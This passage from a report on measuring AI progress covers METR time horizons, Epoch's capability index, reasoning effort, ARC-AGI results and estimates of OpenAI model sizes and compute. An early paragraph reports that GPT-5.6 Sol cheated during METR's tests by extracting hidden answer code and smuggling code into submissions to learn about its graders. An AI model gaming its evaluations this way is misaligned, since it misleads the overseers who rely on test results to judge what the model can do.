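METR's estimates became much less certain in 2026, as models approached the limit of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then used. When METR (2026) introduced that suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also had not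 re-tested models from before 2023, so a trend line that starts at GPT-3 has to combine results from two sets of tasks.

Cheating also complicated the measurements. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would mark its work. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts. A model that finds the answer key has in one sense completed the task, but this is weak evidence that it could do the work. Under their agreement, OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's summary before publication.

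METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon at the frontier doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 17 times what GPT-5's was 13 months earlier, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different task suites.

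The update also included tasks that a program cannot grade, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so faster progress would be expected on tasks of that kind.

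The gap can be very large outside the test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from general test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary jobs, and compares its human times to those of a new employee who does not yet know the project.

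### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR needs people to time every task, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits the index to scores from 264 models on 59 tests, though few of the models have taken every test. If a model that does well on an old test barely scores on a new one, the new test must be harder. With enough such overlaps, Epoch AI can place every model and test on one scale, even when the oldest and newest models have no test in common.

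The model behind the index assigns each AI model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and a larger *a* makes scores rise faster around that point. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales each test so that the score expected from guessing counts as zero, as in the correction for multiple-choice tests. It makes a similar adjustment at the top of the scale when it knows that some of the test's own answers are wrong, as with 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath.

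Suppose a test has *D* = 140 and *a* = 0.15. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126, so −*a*(*C* − *D*) is 2.1 and its expected score on this invented test is 1/(1 + e^2.1), or about 11%. GPT-5, at 150, would be expected to score 82%. The expected scores for models at 166 and 169 are 98.0% and 98.7%, a difference of less than one question on a 100-question test, so the index needs harder tests to separate them.

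The score has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and derived every other value from the fit. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's main models with Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Model | Release of the version tested | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 113 | 105–118 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 124–131 |
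| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | 135–139 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153 | 152–155 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 | 156–161 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 159–164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166, later 169 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 174 | – |

The last two rows come from separate reports. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives it 169. The score probably changed because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. The newsletter also gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

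On this scale, GPT-4 was 13 points above GPT-3.5, GPT-5 was 24 above GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra was 16 to 19 above GPT-5. The first gap is the least certain because it depends on which snapshots are compared. It would be only 4 points between GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot, which scored 118, and GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, which scored 122. GPT-3 has no score because Epoch AI found too little data on models from before 2023.

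When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, GPT-5's 24-point lead over GPT-4 implies a 27-fold increase in time horizon, close to the 25-fold increase METR measured. METR's time horizons are one of the index's 59 inputs, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent measures would be.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has such equal steps. One more degree of temperature is always the same amount of extra heat, but he argues that a small rise in an AI score can reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. Scores can therefore rank models but cannot show how much better one is. He is right that the fitted curve alone cannot establish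 equal steps, so it is unsafe to conclude from the index that GPT-5's jump was nearly twice as big as GPT-4's. The ranking from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to GPT-5 to GPT-6 is not in doubt.

A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the index's mathematics tests, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The top score does not imply that a model can replace an employee, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

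### What reasoning models changed

The index rose faster once reasoning models appeared. After OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, the best score climbed by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason before answering, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4.5, which does not reason before answering, was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, but it scored 5 points below o1, which was two months older.

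A spreadsheet test separates the effect of reasoning from that of a newer model. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on about 500 questions about synthetic private-equity spreadsheets that had been converted to plain text. Some questions only require looking up a value, while others require a calculation, such as the average purchase value of the companies in each fund. GPT-4o answered 54.1% correctly. GPT-5.2, released 19 months later, answered 57.7% correctly with reasoning switched off and 80.4% with it on.

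The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 without reasoning is about one standard error, so it may be chance. The gain from reasoning is about 23 points, which is far too large to be chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 produced about 11 times as many tokens per question and took 16 seconds instead of 3. Ravnik and colleagues warn that the reasoning setting may also change other things, such as how the model uses tools, and that outsiders cannot switch these on or off separately.

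The test may also underestimate GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The prompt asked for short, direct answers, and GPT-5.2's answers averaged 106 tokens, while GPT-4o's averaged 345. The extra length may have let GPT-4o work through more intermediate steps.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 24.8%, but some of its failures were unrelated to reasoning. Six of the 24 files were too long for it to process, and it answered 33.6% of the remaining questions correctly.

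Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, shows the effect of reasoning effort in more detail. The test has 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including sudoku, and a program checks each solution. Enthusiasts share such puzzles online but rarely post the answers, so contamination is unlikely. GPT-5.2 had one attempt at each puzzle:

| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved, of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.33% |
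| Low | 7 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 28 | 9.3% |
| High | 62 | 20.7% |
| Highest | 81 | 27.0% |

Waugh describes this as an 81-fold improvement. That multiple depends on the one puzzle the model solved without reasoning. If it had solved two, the improvement would have been about 40-fold. The rise of 27 percentage points is much more reliable, though it may be too low because 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before the model returned an answer and were counted as unsolved. A server time limit of around three hours apparently caused these failures.

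Raising the reasoning effort improved results more than moving to a newer version. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 6.0% of the puzzles, GPT-5.1 solved 7.7% and GPT-5.2 solved 9.3%. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is ten puzzles, or about 1.5 standard errors. GPT-5.2 solved 34 more puzzles at high effort than at medium. The comparison between versions is also less exact than it seems, because OpenAI may give each version a different amount of thinking time at "medium".

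The effect of effort depends on the quality of the model, because more time helps only a model that can use it. OpenAI's reinforcement learning taught these models to use extra time. Waugh found that models from before late 2024 solved none or almost none of the puzzles.

GPT-6 Astra gives evidence that OpenAI's models have also improved without visible reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its 50% time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it cannot write a chain of thought first. Earlier work by the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, while GPT-5.5 had saturated only four. It is not comparable with METR's figures because the tasks differ. It does show that, although models with reasoning off improved little on spreadsheets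 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, this was not a lasting limit.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a solver handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The third version, launched in March 2026, has 135 small game-like environments without instructions. The solver must experiment to find out what the goal is and how to reach it.

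The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The table includes later results. The figures in its first two columns for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
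|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| o3 | 75.7% (preview) | 3% (released version) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Each new version of the test revealed a weakness that the previous version no longer detected. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly mastered the static puzzles but did badly in the interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra closed most of that gap within months.

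The size of GPT-6 Astra's advance depends on the test setup. ARC Prize ran the model twice (EconoTimes, 2026). Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. It scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting in an adapted setup, which let it reuse earlier work by carrying its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressing long conversations. The adapted run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the standard run. OpenAI compares the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although its note about the adapted setup mentions only Astra. If Sol's score came from the standard setup, the increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is the safer measure of what changed in the model.

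Astra's score in the standard setup is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because that setup treats them all alike. But the standard setup also discards the model's reasoning between moves, which is an unusual handicap, since a person playing the same games remembers earlier moves. OpenAI says that the changes in the adapted setup better match real use and do not target this test in particular. In the adapted run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

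The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Between the two Astra models, the standard score rose by 7.6 points and the adapted score by 0.1. The adapted setup has reached its ceiling, so only the standard one can still measure progress.

### Testing a system instead of a model

The setup affects scores on other tests too. When Waugh let GPT-5.2 make moves one at a time and check the board for broken rules, its success rate at the highest effort rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the puzzles it tried both ways. With no reasoning, the tools did not help, and the model solved none of 30 puzzles. METR chooses among several programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps, and tunes them on separate tasks before the real test.

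In ChatGPT, even the model could vary, because GPT-5's router sent each request to either the fast model or the reasoning model. The choice depended on the request's complexity, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought, for example by writing "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions answered instead. Two people could therefore put the same question to "GPT-5" and get answers from different models.

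Ravnik and colleagues did not test a router, but the GPT-5.2 spreadsheet results show how much one could affect a chatbot's score. A router that sent a random half of the questions to the reasoning mode would score about 69%, midway between the fast mode's 57.7% and the reasoning mode's 80.4%. A perfect router would send only the 42% of questions that the fast mode gets wrong, and would score at least 80.4% with less than half of the extra thinking. A company could raise or lower its chatbot's score within this range without retraining either model.

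Most published scores are a model's best result across effort settings. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's results this way, and Epoch AI does the same in its index. OpenAI adds that answers in ChatGPT may differ slightly because the instructions and tools are different. A fast model sold under the same version number can be much weaker. Epoch AI rates GPT-5.5 at 159 and GPT-5.5 Instant at 144, a wider gap than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

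The same ambiguity makes it harder to relate these scores to scale. GPT-5 may not have a single size, because its fast model and reasoning model could have different parameter counts. OpenAI has published neither count.

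## Size estimates from leaks, hardware and prices

Outsiders have tried to use leaks, the chips OpenAI trains on, and the price and speed of its finished models to estimate the figures it withholds. The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but most of the numbers behind it trace back to a single article. Estimates for later models are less certain, and for GPT-6 Astra, reasonable assumptions give results that differ more than tenfold.

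### The leaked account of GPT-4

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published the most detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong attributed their information to "many sources" and argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because competitors could copy it, not because it was dangerous. The detailed figures were for paying subscribers but soon leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*. The table combines The Decoder's list with two other summaries of the leak, *Leaked Details on GPT-4* and *GPT-4 Tokens*.

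| Quantity | Leaked figure for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion, in 120 layers |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| Experts used per token | 2 |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, counting repeats |
| Chips | About 25,000 Nvidia A100s |
| Length of the run | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilisation | 32% to 36% |
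| Training compute | About 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost of the run | About $63 million |

The parameter counts are consistent with each other. Two experts together have 222 billion parameters, which leaves 58 billion of the 280 billion active parameters for the parts of the network that every token passes through. Adding those 58 billion to the parameters of all sixteen experts gives 1.83 trillion.

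If the figures are right, GPT-4 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but only 1.6 times as many active ones, and it processed 43 times as many tokens during training. Training compute would therefore have risen almost 70-fold, mostly because of the additional text.

### Two calculations that agree

There are two ways to calculate the training compute from these figures. The first multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With the middle of each leaked range,

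*C* ≈ 25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second uses the 6*ND* rule with the active parameters:

*C* ≈ 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results are probably not independent, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needed, 6*ND*, by the number the chips could have performed at full speed. Dividing 2.18 × 10²⁵ by the most that 25,000 A100s could do gives 36% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run, which match the ends of the leaked range. Whoever compiled the figures probably derived the utilisation this way, in which case the two calculations were bound to agree.

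The agreement still rules out some errors. Careless or invented figures could have implied a utilisation of 3% or 150%, whereas about a third is believable for a very large run. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes the low utilisation partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. But a model with half the active parameters and twice the tokens would give the same utilisation, so the calculation supports the compute figure better than it supports the parameter count or the token count. The $63 million cost adds no further evidence, since it is 57 million chip-hours multiplied by about $1.10.

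The summaries also contain errors. *Leaked Details on GPT-4* gives 560 trillion operations for each pass through the network. That figure would be right for 1,000 tokens, but a single token needs about 2 × 280 billion operations, or 0.56 trillion.

### Support from Nvidia

In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and needed several trillion training tokens, according to AIwire (2024). In the same speech he said that training a model with trillions of parameters took 30 billion quadrillion operations, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. That is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1.4 times the leaked figure.

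Jim Fan, an Nvidia research manager and former OpenAI intern, also put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* quotes his claim that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives the peak 16-bit speed of a Blackwell chip as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, 2,000 chips would need 55% utilisation to reach the leaked total in 90 days, or half that with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. His claim is therefore at least compatible with the leak. Nvidia also used a model it called "GPT-MoE-1.8T" in its published speed comparisons, without mentioning GPT-4.

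Nvidia supplied the chips, so its staff may well have known the real number, or they may have taken the figure from the leak, which had been public for eight months. Windows Report notes that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it. Huang's remark is decent evidence for the total parameter count but little evidence for the 280 billion active parameters or the 13 trillion tokens, which determine the compute.

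OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. That date supports the leaked claim that GPT-4 was trained on A100 chips, because the A100's successor, the H100, was not yet available in large numbers.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. OpenAI has published neither input, so the estimate probably rests on the same leak and should not count as a second confirmation.

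### What speed and price can reveal

Anyone can measure how fast a chatbot writes, and speed puts a limit on size. To produce a token, the chips must read every active parameter from memory. For a single user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read each second. Patel and Wong applied this to an ordinary model with a trillion parameters, all of them active. Eight H100s together read about 27 trillion bytes a second, and at two bytes per parameter the model occupies 2 trillion bytes. Even if it fitted in their memory, they could produce at most 13 tokens a second. Patel and Wong reckoned that the fastest readers need 33. GPT-4 kept up with human reading on older chips and cost only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, so they concluded that only some of its parameters could be active. The argument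 is sound, but it takes from their sources the premise that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters in the first place.

Price gives another limit, provided that OpenAI does not sell at a loss. In late 2024 GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens. If a chip costs $3 an hour, it must produce at least 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second, to pay for itself. Each token takes about 2*N* operations, and an H100 or the similar H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ a second. With *u* for the utilisation,

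*N* ≤ *u* × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 83) ≈ *u* × 6 × 10¹²

At a utilisation of 30%, GPT-4o could have had up to 1.8 trillion active parameters. At 5%, which is realistic when the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, the limit is 300 billion. If OpenAI charged three times its costs, these limits would fall to 600 billion and 100 billion, so the upper limit estimated from price alone varies 18-fold.

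Combining price with speed narrows the range of possible sizes, because a company usually has to trade one for the other. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, so each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slow each user's answer. Outsiders can see the price and speed, but not the batch size, the type of chip or the number of bytes per parameter. Halving the bytes per parameter doubles the maximum speed without changing the parameter count.

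Batching also makes output speed depend on a model's total parameters as well as its active ones. In GPT-4's leaked design, each token uses two of 16 experts. If 32 tokens in a batch choose their experts at random, the chance that a given expert goes unused is (14/16)³², or about 1.4%, so the chips have to read almost all 1.8 trillion parameters at every step.

Speed alone can be a misleading guide to a model's size. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode produces tokens up to eight times as fast as its Standard mode. Someone who only timed the two modes might conclude that Ultrafast was a model an eighth of the size.

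### GPT-4o as a smaller model

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used price and speed to estimate the size of GPT-4o. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and produced at most about 55 tokens a second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150.

Erdil then used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate how fast and cheaply H200 chips could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4. GPT-4o's price and speed best fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which would put the total anywhere from 100 to 400 billion.

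The error could be even larger if GPT-4o is built differently, because the calculation assumes it is a smaller copy of GPT-4 as the leak describes it. The conclusion that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4 is much more certain than the estimate of its size. By then, open models with 70 and 123 billion parameters were scoring better than the original GPT-4, so OpenAI clearly did not need 1.8 trillion parameters to match it.

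A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice its figure for GPT-4. It had no hardware details for GPT-4o, so it estimated the compute from test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve relating scores to compute among models whose compute is known, then used the curve to find the compute that would match GPT-4o's score. It then took the median across tests. On models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated the compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o.

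Estimates of this kind can't help show how much of a gain in reasoning came from compute, because they are based on the assumption that reasoning and compute are linked.

The size and compute estimates for GPT-4o are also hard to reconcile. If GPT-4o uses about 35 billion active parameters, an eighth as many as GPT-4, then training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply about 180 trillion training tokens, 14 times GPT-4's leaked total. If all 200 billion of its parameters are active, the same compute would imply 32 trillion. Either GPT-4o is less sparse than GPT-4, or OpenAI trained it on an enormous amount of text, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

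### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was visibly more expensive to run than GPT-4o. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists its price as $150 per million output tokens, ten times GPT-4o's original $15. It also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the company had to train the model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's hardware than about its compute. From satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third party's estimate, it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Assuming a utilisation of 35%, close to the leaked figure for GPT-4, the extremes are

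40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 days ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 165 days ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or between 5 and 23 times GPT-4's compute. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true value probably lies well inside this range. On the other hand, pictures of one site could miss part of a run that used several clusters.

Epoch AI also has a lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it appears to have derived from test scores. The hardware estimate deserves more weight because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size, and inferring compute from scores underestimates such models.

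Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. This comparison covers only the final training run. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

OpenAI has not said what base model GPT-5 started from, so any estimate of its training compute depends on a guess about the base. For o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning added between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. If GPT-5's base took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning added 30%, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the full ranges for both GPT-4o and reinforcement learning, the total could be between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

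Even 30% may be too low, because Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, the total would be 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is still below the hardware range for GPT-4.5 but above the estimate from its test scores, so the claim that compute fell depends partly on which GPT-4.5 figure is right. It also depends on which training is counted. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, which Epoch AI considers plausible in general, one could argue for counting that model's training too.

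| Model | Observed, or stated by OpenAI | Leaked, estimated or assumed | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training around August 2022 | Chips, length of run, utilisation, active parameters, tokens | About 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | Test scores | Relation between scores and compute | 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | Training across several clusters; satellite images of one site | Number of chips, length of run, utilisation | 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
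| GPT-5 | No input to the calculation | Base model, share of reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 6.5 × 10²⁵ |

### OpenAI's spending on compute

Spending figures show what OpenAI could afford, but not what it spent on any one model. Press reports based on documents for investors put its 2024 costs at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total for research and training to $5 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, that total would be $7 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

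At $2 an hour, $5 billion would rent about 285,000 H100s for a year. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, including $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or about $480 million using the middle of each range. The largest model OpenAI had released therefore probably used about a tenth of that year's $5 billion research and training budget. Much of the rest would have gone to experiments, smaller models and runs that never led to a release.

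Total spending is a poor guide to the size of the next model. Between 2024 and 2025, the projected budget for research and training compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, but the final training run for the flagship model probably shrank.

OpenAI's hardware capacity at least limits how large its training runs could have been. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have continued the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. Josh You thought using that many for one run would have been irresponsible, because OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

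That ceiling has since risen quickly. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

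### The chips behind GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, but Brockman told Stratechery that the company would not discuss the model's internal details or architecture. In September 2026 Huang repeated the number, identified the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs and wrote that 400,000 more were coming, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

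PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) took the number in Huang's post to mean server racks. He must have meant individual GPUs, because 100,000 of these racks, at 72 GPUs each, would hold 7.2 million GPUs, several times Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute OpenAI had.

The length of the run, the utilisation and the precision (the number of bits the chips use for each number) are still not public. The table assumes exactly 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits.

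| Length of run | Precision | Utilisation | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 16-bit | 20% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 days | 16-bit | 35% | 7.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 days | 8-bit | 35% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 180 days | 8-bit | 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |

The highest result is 13.5 times the lowest, with the length of the run accounting for a factor of 3, the precision for 2 and the utilisation for 2.25. Astra's compute could be from 12 to about 160 times GPT-4's leaked figure. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Astra's could be larger or smaller.

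These scenarios assume that all the chips worked on the run from start to finish, which OpenAI has not said. It also has not said how the time was divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating practice attempts one token at a time. The lowest scenario also falls within the range for GPT-4.5, so the chip count alone does not prove that Astra used more compute. OpenAI's description of the run as its largest so far is better evidence.

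An exact compute figure would not determine Astra's size either. With 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 6*ND* rule gives about 13 trillion active parameters for 10 trillion tokens and 1.3 trillion for 100 trillion tokens. OpenAI disclosed "more than 10 trillion" text tokens, which hardly helps to choose between these estimates.

The figures of around ten trillion parameters that circulate for OpenAI's newest models have no traceable source and are best treated as rumour. People can easily reach that number without inside information. Erdil got close to it in 2024 by extending the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to show that the models had stopped following that trend.

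## Size estimates from the models' answers

Estimates from chips, prices and speed depend on guesses about equipment that outsiders never see. Another approach uses only the model's answers. The number of parameters limits some features of a model's output, such as how many obscure facts it can recall. Researchers can measure such a feature in open models, whose sizes are public, work out how it changes with size, and use that relationship to estimate the size of a closed model. Two 2026 studies did this for OpenAI's models. Their results for GPT-4o fit the earlier estimate from price and speed, but their estimates for later models span a very wide range.

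### Counting obscure facts

Reasoning tests are a poor guide to size because small models keep getting better at them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared open models with different release dates, controlling for size. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while recall of obscure facts rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

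Li argues that better training can teach a small model a method, but the model has to store a fact such as the year a particular town was founded, because no method will produce it. A year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ = 512. From earlier experiments, other researchers estimated that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters could hold at most 200 to 400 billion bits of facts.

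The 1,400 questions Li wrote serve as a sample of what a model knows. Under this limit, a model could store all the answers in about 6,300 parameters, even at 9 bits each, so the limit alone does not give the model's size. Training text repeats a few facts very often and mentions most rarely. Larger models retain more of the rare facts, so the obscurity of the facts a model knows is a clue to its size.

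Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six models that ranged from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and questions that all six got wrong went into the seventh. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth the founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810), and the seventh the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Many of the harder questions name a little-known computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

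Li later dropped 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. On 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score *A* rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of *N*, the number of parameters in billions:

*A* = 0.159 log₁₀ *N* + 0.242

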